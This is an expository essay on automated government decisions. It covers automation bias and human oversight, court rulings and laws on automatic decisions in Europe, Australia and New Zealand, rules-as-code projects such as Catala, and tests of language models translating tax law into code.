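Results about forecasts apply only partly to rule-based programs. An official can find out whether Ana's 400 was a loan, but nobody can look up how well a teacher will perform next year. That should make a rule-based program's mistakes easier to catch. Its mistakes also repeat, so an official who has understood what is wrong with rule 2 can recognise the problem in every later file. But most people know that a forecast can be wrong, while a trace in which every step follows from the last may seem to leave nothing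 to question.

### When people notice mistakes

Staff at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of suspected maltreatment to investigate, using a risk score that a trained model gives each report. For a time, a technical fault caused the program to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* finds that staff noticed some of the mistakes and followed the recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

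The staff missed some wrong scores, but they could notice when a score did not fit because they had heard the caller's account and could consult records about the family. A case officer who sees only the total of 1,300 has nothing to compare it with. If she could also see the individual payments, she might ask about a transfer from someone with Ana's surname.

The same study also cites earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure seemed to make people rely too heavily on a program. Having to answer to other people for a decision reduced this automation bias. An agency that sets a target of 60 files a day and never asks its officials to explain a decision creates bad conditions for checking a program's answers.

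Professional training does not always keep people from being misled by a computer's wrong answer. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes a 2003 experiment in which Tsai and colleagues gave physicians computer advice on electrocardiograms, which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. Correct advice made the physicians more accurate. When the advice was wrong, they did far worse than they had without any, even though they knew enough to read many of these electrocardiograms correctly.

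Showing people a program's reasons has had mixed results. *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* reports an experiment in which 529 people played a decision-making game with a program that sometimes gave wrong advice. People who said they knew the type of task well reported more trust in the program but followed it less. But when the program showed them explanations, they became prone to automation bias. The paper also reports that explanations swayed only people with very little self-reported familiarity with the task, which is hard to reconcile with the finding about people who knew it well. The experiment and Dijkstra's finding about if-then rules are at least a reason to test an explanation on officials before counting it as a safeguard.

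Much probably depends on whether the explanation contains something an official can check. "Salary 900, transfer from private account 400" gives the official a reason to phone Ana, while "Monthly income: 1,300" only repeats the program's conclusion.

A person who checks a computer's answer also needs the power to act on what she learns. *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* (Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis, 2021) argues that people remain accountable for a decision however much of it a computer produces, so officials should have enough authority to control the system and deal with bad results. The argument is based on administrative law, and the paper reports no experiment of its own. Mitrou and colleagues want more human control where important facts are not in the data, where it is unclear which law applies, or where someone has to balance competing rights.

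An official can lack authority even when she does the calculation herself. In the first version of Robodebt, staff divided yearly incomes by 26 because that was the procedure, so concentrating harder would not have helped them.

### Oversight on paper, and who takes the blame

Many governments have responded to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that they assume an ability people have not shown. His argument has two steps:

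1. The available evidence suggests that people are unable to perform the oversight that these policies expect of them.
2. If so, the policies make faulty or controversial programs look acceptable without fixing them. Agencies feel safer than they should, and both they and their suppliers can avoid responsibility for the harm.

Officials can take the second step without being careless. Suppose the municipality learns that rule 2 sometimes counts loans as income. It could rewrite the rule, or keep it and announce that a case officer now reviews each refusal. The announcement takes less thought and sounds reassuring, but if the officer has three minutes for each file and sees only the total, Ana will still be refused.

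Green's first step is too sweeping if it means that people can never do this work. The hotline staff followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, and Tessec seems to have helped officials decide better. But he is right that a policy should not assume that people can do it. He proposes that an agency first justify using a program and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification democratically before the agency could adopt the program.

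The municipality could collect such evidence fairly cheaply by slipping 50 invented applications with wrong answers into the normal workload, counting how many the case officers correct, and removing them all before any letters go out. There would be a good argument for the review if the officers corrected 45, but for spending the money on better rules if they corrected only 5. The test would not cover mistakes its designer had not thought of, such as counting loans.

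A person who is supposed to check a program can also end up taking the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the nearest human operator may absorb the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the system and of those who built it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of an Air France airliner in 2009.

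In Ana's municipality, the refusal might carry the name of the case officer who clicked "approve". If a court annulled it, the officer's manager could say she should have checked the bank statement. She did have a duty to check, but the designer wrote rule 2, and the manager decided how many files she had to finish that day.

Elish describes a real danger, though blame does not always fall on the person nearest the mistake. In the Robodebt affair, the findings of corrupt conduct concerned two senior officials, not the compliance officers who handled the files. Sometimes the nearest person also deserves the blame. The solicitor in *Al-Haroun* could have looked up the rulings he cited in an ordinary legal database. Blame should depend on whether the person had the information, time and authority to prevent the mistake, and an agency can establish that before anything goes wrong.

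Officials who work without a program also make mistakes, and these can be just as unfair. Dutch student grants officials once gave a girl less money because she could sew. Removing a program because people check it badly could therefore leave applicants worse off. To find out, an agency would have to compare three arrangements on the same files: the program alone, the officials alone, and the officials with the program.

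A person using a program does not always decide better than the person or the program alone. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen showed this with a simple analysis of probabilities in the 1989 paper *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* They found that a fallible program's value depends heavily on whether its users can recognise when the program, or their own judgement, is likely to be wrong. If they cannot, considering the advice but sometimes rejecting it is counterproductive. They can then do worse than they would alone, even if the program by itself does much better than they do.

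### What an override rate can reveal

Agencies can easily count how often officials override a program, and may offer the figure as evidence that human review works. Suppose two offices, North and South, use the same program, which proposes whether to pay or refuse a grant. In each office, 50 of the program's 1,000 proposals are wrong, and officials override 50 proposals, so the override rate is 5 percent.

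| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals before review | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong proposals that officials corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Correct proposals that officials changed to wrong ones | 10 | 45 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 90 |

North's officials removed more than half of the errors, while South's nearly doubled them. If South's officials would have made 80 wrong decisions without the program, their 90 errors with it are more than either they or the program would have made alone, which is what Lehner and colleagues warned about.

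The rate can't distinguish the two offices, so someone has to recheck the overrides and a sample of the proposals that officials accepted. In North, 10 of the 950 accepted proposals were wrong, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one wrong proposal. In South, 45 were wrong, so a sample of the same size would contain about five. Samples this small vary by chance, so a careful agency would check several hundred accepted proposals.

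A very low override rate is also ambiguous. Officials may have found nothing to correct, approved everything without reading it, or given up because each override required a form and a supervisor's signature. But a low rate becomes informative once a separate check has established roughly how many proposals are wrong. If 50 in 1,000 are wrong and officials override only 5, they have corrected at most 10 percent of the errors.

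Comparing override rates over time and between rules can also help an agency find rules that may need review. If most overrides concern refusals that depended partly on rule 2, the designer has good reason to reread that rule. To find such a pattern, he would need to record the trace with each override and ask the official for a short reason. A falling rate is harder to interpret, because he may have repaired the rule or officials may have grown tired of correcting it.

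Some corrections never appear in the figures. If the case officer telephones Ana before entering her income, learns that her sister lent her the 400, and types 900, the program pays the grant under rule 3 and records no override. In the statistics the program appears to have been right, and the designer does not learn that an official had to work around rule 2.

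## What courts and legislatures require of automatic decisions, 2017 to 2026

An official who quietly types 900 helps Ana, but rule 2 stays in the program. Changing the rule usually requires someone with a legal right to see it, to have a person reconsider the refusal, or to ask a judge to annul the refusal. From 2017, courts in Australia and Europe began to rule on when people have these rights if a program makes the decision, and several legislatures have since changed those rights.

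### Is a program's output a decision?

Normally, a decision binds the agency that made it, and people can appeal only against a decision. So it matters whether a letter counts as a decision when no official has considered its contents.

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An official discussed the request with Pintarich by phone, then keyed details into a computer template for bulk letters. The resulting letter contained an agreement to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January, described as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The official had never read the letter, and testified that he had made no decision about the interest and could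 not explain how the sentence mentioning it came to be included. The office later cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled against Pintarich by two judges to one. All three judges agreed with him that the tax office's letter read as an offer to settle his whole debt. But the majority held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The official had sent the letter without reaching any conclusion about the interest, so there had been no decision, and the tax office could make a less generous one later.

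Justice Kerr disagreed, reasoning that the official had the authority to cancel the interest and was doing his ordinary job, and that anyone would have taken the letter for a decision. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. He thought it would undermine administrative law if an agency could disown such a letter by pointing to what its official had been thinking. He added that government departments already relied on computers for bulk decisions, so the legal idea of a decision had to allow for decisions that no human mind had reached.

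The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but thought the situation unlikely to arise often. Kerr doubted this, and he was probably right. In the Dutch housing assistance program that Groothuis studied, for example, nobody read the letters before they went out.

The majority did not rule on programs that decide alone, and they accepted that their test might not suit every legal question. Taken literally, though, the test would mean that a fully automatic refusal is not a decision, so Ana might have nothing to appeal against. She could argue that the municipality still has to decide her application, but this would win her at most a fresh answer, perhaps from the same program. The test is more useful to an agency that wants to withdraw something its computer has sent. A legislature can avoid the problem by providing that a program's output counts as the agency's decision, as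 Australia has done in its law on business names.

The European Union's highest court instead looked first at the effect on the person. A German lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions and it only supplied information.

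Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it calculated the score, and the bank would have to explain a calculation it did not know.

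The same gap can exist between government agencies. Suppose Ana's municipality passes on a monthly income figure of 1,300 to a housing agency, which stops her rent subsidy because of it. By the Court's reasoning, the municipality's calculation might count as a decision that she could challenge with the municipality. But the Court was dealing with a prediction of future behaviour, and a judge might regard an income figure as an ordinary fact.

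The reasoning might also apply to decision support inside one office. If case officers very rarely override the program's proposals, a court could find that the proposals are the real decisions, and the low override rate would be some evidence for that finding.

### Must the agency disclose the rules?

In May 2017 the Dutch Council of State ruled on AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen a livestock farm or a road will deposit on protected nature areas. Authorities relied on its results when they granted permits. The court reasoned that opponents could not contest a permit effectively without being able to check what had gone into the calculation. It required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program fully, in good time, without waiting for a request, and in a form that outsiders could use.

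AERIUS is a calculation model, not a list of if-then rules, but rule 2 is the kind of choice the judges had in mind. If the same duty applied to Ana's grant, the municipality would have to publish the rule before it refused anyone. A welfare organisation could object to the rule without waiting for an applicant with a loan. But the ruling did not quickly open all Dutch programs to scrutiny, as van Eck's findings from the following year show.

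In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled on a program the education ministry had used to assign teachers hired under a 2015 school reform. Some teachers complained that it had ignored their preferences and sent them to distant provinces, and nobody could tell them why. In judgment 2270 the court did not object to the use of a computer as such, but it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form, subject to the usual duties of openness. It held that people must be able to find out who wrote the rule, how it was developed, how it reaches a result, what priorities it follows and which data it uses, and that a court must be able to review all of this. The ministry could not show how the program had placed the teachers, which the court considered sufficient reason to rule against it.

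The Italian judges also held that an agency exercises its discretion when it designs the program, because the computer has none when it runs. Bovens and Zouridis had described this shift of discretion to the design stage in Dutch agencies in 2002. Under the judgment, a judge who reviews the agency's discretion must now examine the program's design.

The CJEU considered disclosure again after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that the customer could understand which of her data it had used and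 how. The court suggested that it could help to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

Handing over the algorithm would not be a sufficient explanation, because most people could not understand it. The German lawyer Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, adds that a full description of every step would not be sufficient either. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A national law may not exempt trade secrets from disclosure in every case. The supplier of a program therefore can't block an explanation just by calling its rules confidential.

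Ana might receive an explanation of this kind: "We counted 1,300 as your income, including a transfer of 400 from a private account. With an income under 1,200 you would have received the grant." She would see the mistake at once, but might miss it if she read the municipality's whole rule base. Such explanations are also easy to produce from a rule base because the trace already contains the facts and the limit, whereas with a trained model someone has to work out which facts made the difference.

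A welfare organisation that read Ana's letter would learn little about how the program treats other people. For that, it would need the kind of disclosure the Dutch court required. An agency that wanted people to find its mistakes would provide both the letter and the disclosure, since applicants know their own circumstances and organisations can compare many cases.

The European right to an explanation is clearest where the decision is fully automatic. If the municipality has a case officer click "approve" on the program's decisions, it may argue that Article 22 no longer applies and that it does not have to explain the program's logic to Ana. Green warned that human oversight can make a faulty program look acceptable, and here it could also deprive Ana of her explanation. She could cite *OQ v Land Hessen* in reply, but she would have to show how heavily the officer relied on the program,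 and the municipality holds the figures.

### Must a person be involved?

The CJEU reads Article 22 of the GDPR as prohibiting automatic decisions in principle, even if nobody invokes it. The article allows such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person has explicitly consented.

Government agencies mostly need the exception for decisions authorised by law. Article 22 requires only "suitable measures" for these decisions, while for the other two exceptions it guarantees at least the right to have a person intervene, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* the Court held that "suitable measures" must include at least the same rights. An EU country can therefore let a program refuse Ana without anyone looking at her file, as long as someone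 looks at it when she asks.

This lets Ana have a decision corrected only after it has been made. She must realise that something is wrong, know that she can ask for a person to review it, and get by without the grant in the meantime. The reviewer also needs authority to depart from rule 2. If the reviewer only confirms that the payments add up to 1,300, the municipality has provided human intervention without helping her.

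In December 2019, in further judgments on the assignment of teachers, the Italian Council of State set a more demanding role for people by holding that the decision process must include someone who can check, confirm or refute the automatic result. Someone who only adds up the payments again could not refute anything that follows from rule 2.

Legislatures can also decide where automatic decisions are acceptable. Estonia authorised them in 2019 for taxes, environmental fees and unemployment insurance. Its Taxation Act lets the tax authority issue decisions without an official, and the finance ministry draws up a more detailed list of these decisions. Pilving, a judge of the Estonian Supreme Court, and Mikiver, an adviser at the justice ministry, think this broad power is acceptable because tax law uses fairly precise terms. They argue that a power to automate any administrative decision could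 violate the constitution, since licences, benefits and policing each raise their own problems. They also think parliament may have to authorise automation where an official approves the decisions without really reviewing them.

Their argument is persuasive for terms that are open to interpretation. Designers choose an interpretation while building the program, and Pilving and Mikiver point out that the people affected have no effective chance to take part in that choice. A parliament that debates one benefit at a time might at least ask what "income" means for that benefit. But tax law also raises such questions, as the dispute over IR35 shows.

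Britain kept its own version of Article 22 when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifted that version's general ban on significant automatic decisions, so most are now permitted. Organisations that make such decisions must tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

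After a refusal, Ana would have much the same rights under the British Act as under EU law. Before making an automatic decision, a British agency still needs a lawful basis for using her data, but it no longer needs a contract, her explicit consent or a law that specifically authorises the decision. Parliament therefore loses a chance to examine the program before it starts.

The Act is clearer than the GDPR about nominal reviewers, because it treats a decision as automatic if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Clicking "approve" without looking at the case should not count as meaningful involvement. But the Act also lets the government define the term in regulations. A minister who wanted fewer decisions to count as automatic could set a low standard, and the applicant would have to persuade a court that the regulations went too far.

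### New Zealand's general power to automate benefits

In 2026 New Zealand adopted the kind of general power that Pilving and Mikiver had warned about. The Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill passed its third reading on 29 May, according to the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), a statement by the governing party. Because Parliament debated it under urgency, the bill skipped the select committee, where the public can comment, as Crimp reported in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions*. It became an Act when it received royal assent on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament's official record, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026).

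The Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), a statement that officials prepared for parliament, defines an automated decision as one with no substantial human involvement. Earlier law allowed automated decisions on benefits only for a few specific purposes. The new Act lets the Ministry approve an automated system "to make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under the provisions it specifies, with appropriate safeguards.

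The ministry argues that many of its millions of yearly decisions are simple and that automating them gives staff more time to talk to people about work. In *Modernising our processes* (2026), its benefits service, Work and Income, promises to tell people when a program has made a decision about them and to have a person carry out any review they request. It describes the programs as rules-based and says it will use them where no discretion is required. If officials can't remove or sufficiently reduce unintended bias in a process, the ministry's internal standard for automatic decisions requires them to bring people back into it.

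The Green Party (2026) objected that a computer cannot see a person's circumstances or weigh how a refusal will affect them, and compared the law with Robodebt. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) pointed out that the ministry itself decides which cases are simple, and objected that the standard is an internal document which the ministry can change without parliament. This last objection is mostly right, though the law now sets out what the standard must take into account and requires the ministry to consult the Human Rights Commissioner and others on it.

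The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the general power. A committee that advises on the design of legislation warned the ministry about the risks of such a broad provision, and the ministry then strengthened the oversight in the bill.

The first uses of the power are much narrower than the power itself. The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), dated 1 July, covers yearly reviews of two benefits for people who care for children whose parents have died or cannot support them. The program identifies people exempt from the review, continues the benefit for others who confirm online that nothing has changed, and suspends it for those who do not respond by the deadline.

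New Zealand's rule is closer to Michigan's MiDAS than to Robodebt, because both the rule and MiDAS act when someone does not respond. It does not credit people with income they had not earned, as Robodebt's calculation did. A grandmother who is in hospital when the review arrives may lose money although nothing about her grandson has changed. The rule is much milder than MiDAS, since it suspends a payment and does not accuse her of fraud. The ministry must also, where practicable, notify people at least 20 working days before they have to provide information. But she can ask a person to reconsider only after she has learned of the suspension.

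The financial effect of the change is less clear than campaigners suggest. CCS Disability Action writes that the government expects the change to reduce benefit payments by $55 million, but it also links almost exactly that sum, $54.5 million, to cuts in a different payment, Temporary Additional Support. The ministry expects the whole automation package, including an earlier law, to save $158 million net over five years. In the new Act, only the policy on children who turn 18 should save money, about $20.5 million.

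Those savings depend on the program removing 18-year-olds from their caregivers' benefits by default. A child stays on the benefit only if the caregiver confirms that the child is still dependent and the ministry is satisfied that the child is still in education and not financially independent. The ministry did not previously require caregivers to confirm dependence. Some of the savings will come from caregivers who were no longer entitled to the money, and some may come from people who missed the letter. The ministry could estimate how much comes from missed letters by telephoning a sample of the caregivers whose payments fell.

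In August, the Public Service Association, a union of public employees, argued in *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) that the ministry had cut too many jobs to monitor its programs properly. It cited an earlier law change after which beneficiaries had their payments wrongly suspended. The union said that people had processed that change, so the ministry could use the same example to argue for more automation. The argument about monitoring is stronger, because a ministry that expects fewer staff to handle more cases will also have fewer people to notice a bad rule.

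The Ministry of Social Development's *Instrument amending Welfare Programmes* (2026) adapted nine more welfare programmes to the Act from 4 September. Anyone can see from the Gazette notice what a computer program may do, but the notice does not contain the rules. Beneficiaries can have a person reconsider a decision, but only the ministry chooses what to automate next. Parliament gave up its vote on each new use, though it could still repeal the ministry's power. CCS Disability Action reports that New Zealand's Law Commission, an independent law reform body, is now reviewing automated decisions across government.

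### Are rule-based systems "AI"?

News reports on the New Zealand bill called the system AI. According to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026), the ministry replied that it would not use generative AI such as ChatGPT. Both could be right, since generative AI is only one kind of AI. Whether a system counts as AI makes little legal difference in New Zealand, which has no law specifically on AI, but in the European Union it can determine whether an agency has to meet a long list of duties.

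The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Inference is the decisive criterion. The system may adapt after people start using it but does not have to, so a program with fixed rules is not automatically excluded.

Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, seems inconsistent about traditional expert systems, in which people write all the rules. It excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". But it also lists logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded, among the techniques that make a system AI.

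The European Commission tried to clarify this in guidelines published in February 2025. They exclude from the definition basic data processing, in which software follows explicit instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling. But they give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI, because these systems reason from specialists' encoded knowledge to draw conclusions about a patient's symptoms. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the definition authoritatively.

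A calculator that adds up Ana's payments and compares the total with 1,200 is therefore very probably not AI, while MYCIN, which chained medical rules together, very probably is. The nationality program also chained rules, but its rules came from a statute rather than from specialists. It is probably AI under the guidelines because it reasons from encoded knowledge, though a lawyer could cite recital 12 to argue otherwise.

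Ana's program shows why the distinction is weak. A designer could put her four rules into an inference engine that works backward from the question of whether to pay the grant, or write them as four lines of ordinary code. The first version might be AI and the second probably would not be, yet both would refuse her because they count the loan. Robodebt's averaging was a division by 26, so a similarly harmful program in Europe could easily fall outside the AI Act.

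If the Act covered simple programs, every spreadsheet in a benefits office might need the documentation and risk controls required for complicated systems. But a limit based on the consequences for people would have suited benefit decisions better than one based on programming technique. The GDPR comes closer to this, because Article 22 applies to automatic decisions with significant effects on people, whatever technique produces them.

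The AI Act covers a rule-based program only if the program counts as AI. It treats systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits as "high-risk". Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The overseer must be able to disregard or override an output and to stop the system, and must stay aware of automation bias. The Act also gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the system's role in it, even if an official made the final decision. This right would cover applicants whose case officer only clicks "approve".

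Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules. Until December 2027, applicants who want to challenge a program will have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national administrative law.

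### Australia's notice requirement

Australia's Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 requires government agencies and larger businesses to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. The duty applies to any "computer program", which avoids the question of what counts as AI. It covers decisions that could significantly affect a person's rights or interests, if the program uses personal information. It applies whether the program makes the decision or does something substantially and directly related to making it, so it can cover decision support even when an official makes the final decision.

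The policy must state what kinds of personal information the programs use and what kinds of decisions they make or help to make. It need not set out the rules or explain an individual result. Ana would learn that a computer uses bank data to decide on grants, but not that it counts loans as income. Journalists and welfare organisations would benefit more, because they could see which agencies use such programs and ask for the rules, but the duty gives nobody a new power to stop a program.

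After the Robodebt inquiry, the Australian government promised a wider law on automated decisions in government. The royal commission wanted independent experts to have access to the rules. It also wanted a consistent legal framework in which people have a clear way to seek review and agencies explain their programs in plain language. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on this framework from November 2024 to January 2025. Access for experts would matter most in a case like Robodebt, provided that they compare the rules with the statute themselves. In Robodebt, the Ombudsman relied on the agency's reading of the statute.

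## Rules as code and language models, 2018 to 2026

Rules as code is the practice of publishing an official version of a law that computers can run, ideally drafted together with the text. The hope is that a program will be easier to compare with its statute if the same people worked on both.

In early 2018 a team of New Zealand policy staff, legal drafters and programmers tried this in a short project called Better Rules. They took existing laws, such as the one that gives low-income homeowners a rebate on local property taxes, and worked on the policy, wording and code together. This way, a programmer can raise a problem while the drafter can still fix it. The drafter of the ambiguous heating supplement rule, for example, could have rewritten the sentence before anyone voted on it.

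Denmark started with the wording of the law instead of the code. In January 2018 the parties in its parliament agreed that new legislation should be "digital-ready", and since July of that year ministries have had to assess whether their bills meet this standard. A digital-ready law has simple rules and, where possible, objective criteria, so that an agency can automate at least part of the work. Bing had worried about this in Norway, because strict criteria tend to replace vague ones. A digital-ready version of Ana's grant might define income as the total of all payments into a bank account. Ana would still be refused, but elected members would have chosen the definition, and anyone could have read it before the vote.

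The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, took up the idea in *Cracking the Code*, a 2020 report by James Mohun and Alex Roberts. Without an official version, every bank, payroll company and agency has to translate the same law into code for itself, and their translations may differ. If the government published one, they could all use it, though they would also share its mistakes.

### What is in use and what is on trial

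Most official code so far translates laws that were already in force. In New South Wales, people planning a community game or a trade promotion can answer questions on a government website and find out at once whether they need permission. The service follows the state's Community Gaming Act 2018 and a 2020 regulation. GovCMS's *Introducing Rules as Code* cites it as an example already in use.

GovCMS is a platform on which Australian agencies run their websites. In 2024 and 2025 it tried out rules as code with 13 agencies and produced 16 prototypes, according to The DropTimes' *GovCMS Makes Rules as Code Available in Production*. They included programs that calculate entitlements or check eligibility and compliance. After the trial, GovCMS made the technology available as a regular service, but the prototypes may not be in use, since each agency must still decide whether to build something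 for the public. A separate Australian project on farming regulations, described in GS1 Australia's *Rules as Code for Agricultural Traceability and Supply Chain Transparency*, was also a pilot.

The GovCMS teams wrote the rules in plain English, then turned them into questions and finally into code for OpenFisca, an open-source program that runs such rules. GovCMS's *Turning policy in to logic* reports that the plain-English rules also appeared on the results page, so users could see how the program reached its answer. Ana might have spotted the problem with rule 2 on such a page.

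The teams often found ambiguities and gaps in the policies they coded. In a project like Better Rules, a drafter could have fixed these before the law passed, but these policies already existed. GovCMS advises agencies to begin with a small piece of regulation with firm, clear requirements. That is sensible for a trial, but the results are then little evidence of how well the approach would work for laws full of words like "reasonable".

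In Australia the code does not replace the legislation, so the Act would still be the law if the gaming website gave a wrong answer. But most users will never read the Act and are likely to rely on the website much as clients rely on HMRC's employment status tool.

### Catala and the logic of exceptions

Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented Catala, a programming language for statutes, in 2021. A Catala file contains the text of the law, with the code for each passage beside it. A lawyer who cannot program can still see which passage a piece of code is meant to express, and ask the programmer about it. If the designer had written Ana's program this way, the line that adds up all payments would be next to the statute's section on income, where a lawyer might well ask about loans.

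Catala also follows the way statutes handle exceptions. A statute often states a general rule in one section and its exceptions in later ones. In the nationality program of the 1980s, the general rule itself had to include the condition that no exception applied. Catala instead uses a form of default logic, in which a general rule holds unless an exception applies. A simplified notation for such a rule is:

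⟨ exceptions | condition : result ⟩

The program works out the result in this order:

1. It tries all the exceptions.
2. If exactly one exception applies, the program uses the result of that exception.
3. If two or more apply, it stops and reports a conflict.
4. If none applies, it checks the condition of the general rule. If the condition is true, it uses the general result. Otherwise this rule gives no result.

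American tax law on the sale of a home shows how this works. Under section 121 of the Internal Revenue Code, a person who has owned a home and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years pays no tax on the first 250,000 dollars of profit. For a married couple who file a joint tax return, the limit is 500,000 dollars if at least one of them owned the home for long enough and both lived there for long enough. (There are further conditions, for example about earlier sales.)

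Suppose a wife bought a house for 300,000 dollars ten years ago, has lived there ever since, and now sells it for 720,000, a profit of 420,000. If her husband has lived there for three years, the exception applies and the limit is 500,000, so the couple owe no tax. If he moved in only a year ago, the exception does not apply and the program uses the general limit of 250,000. The taxable profit is then 170,000 dollars, and at a rate of 15 percent they owe 25,500.

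Now suppose Congress adds a limit of 300,000 dollars for homes bought with a public subsidy, but does not say what limit applies to couples. The programmer can put the new exception beside the new paragraph without changing the general rule. If a couple with a subsidised home meet the conditions of both exceptions, Catala reports a conflict and leaves it unresolved until somebody with legal knowledge decides what limit applies. In ordinary code, the programmer might list one exception first without thinking about it, and the program would always apply that one to such couples.

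Default logic doesn't help with the meaning of the words in a law. If a pilot spends half her nights in a flat near the airport, a court may have to decide whether her house is her main home, while the program needs only a yes or no answer to that question.

Researchers have tested such code against official calculations. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) reports that a Catala version of French family benefits matched the official calculator and revealed a missing rule in OpenFisca. When Merigoux and colleagues coded French housing benefits, they analysed the law and interviewed people, and found many small choices of interpretation. Comparing outputs would not reveal a choice that both programs had made in the same way.

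Merigoux and two colleagues wrote a related tool, Mlang, to replace the ageing software that turns the French tax authority's income tax rules into a working program. In 2021 they reported that the authority was switching to it. According to Bae, Mlang passed all 476 usable tests for 2018 from the authority's private collection, which lawyers had written. This is strong evidence that Mlang calculates tax as those lawyers expect, though a court could still disagree with them. The results are not evidence about Catala, which is a different language.

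### Programs written by language models

Translating legal rules into code by hand requires people who understand both law and programming, and they may need months for one statute. Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text, can draft the code in minutes, but someone then has to check whether the draft is right.

In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, Singhal and Breaux (2025) had a model turn paragraphs from 13 American state laws on data breaches into code. The code passed 89.4 percent of their tests. They wrote the correct versions themselves, so the figure measures how often the model's code matched their reading of the laws.

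*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, by Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), compares three ways of using a model to calculate tax. In the first, the model reads the law and the facts of a case and works out the amount itself. In the second, it writes both the rules and the facts as a program in Prolog, the language of the nationality program, and running the program gives the amount. In the third, people have already written the rules, and the model only translates the facts, with five similar cases as examples. An answer counts as correct only if it is right to the nearest dollar. If the program fails or takes longer than ten seconds, the system gives no answer.

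The test consists of 100 invented American tax cases. The table gives the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and cases without an answer for three OpenAI models:

| | Model calculates | Model writes rules and facts | Model writes only facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |

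All three models gave fewer wrong answers when they wrote a program than when they calculated directly. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also gave fewer correct answers this way, because many of their programs did not run. Rules written by people made the largest difference. These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but the results suggest that official code could make language models considerably more useful for tax advice.

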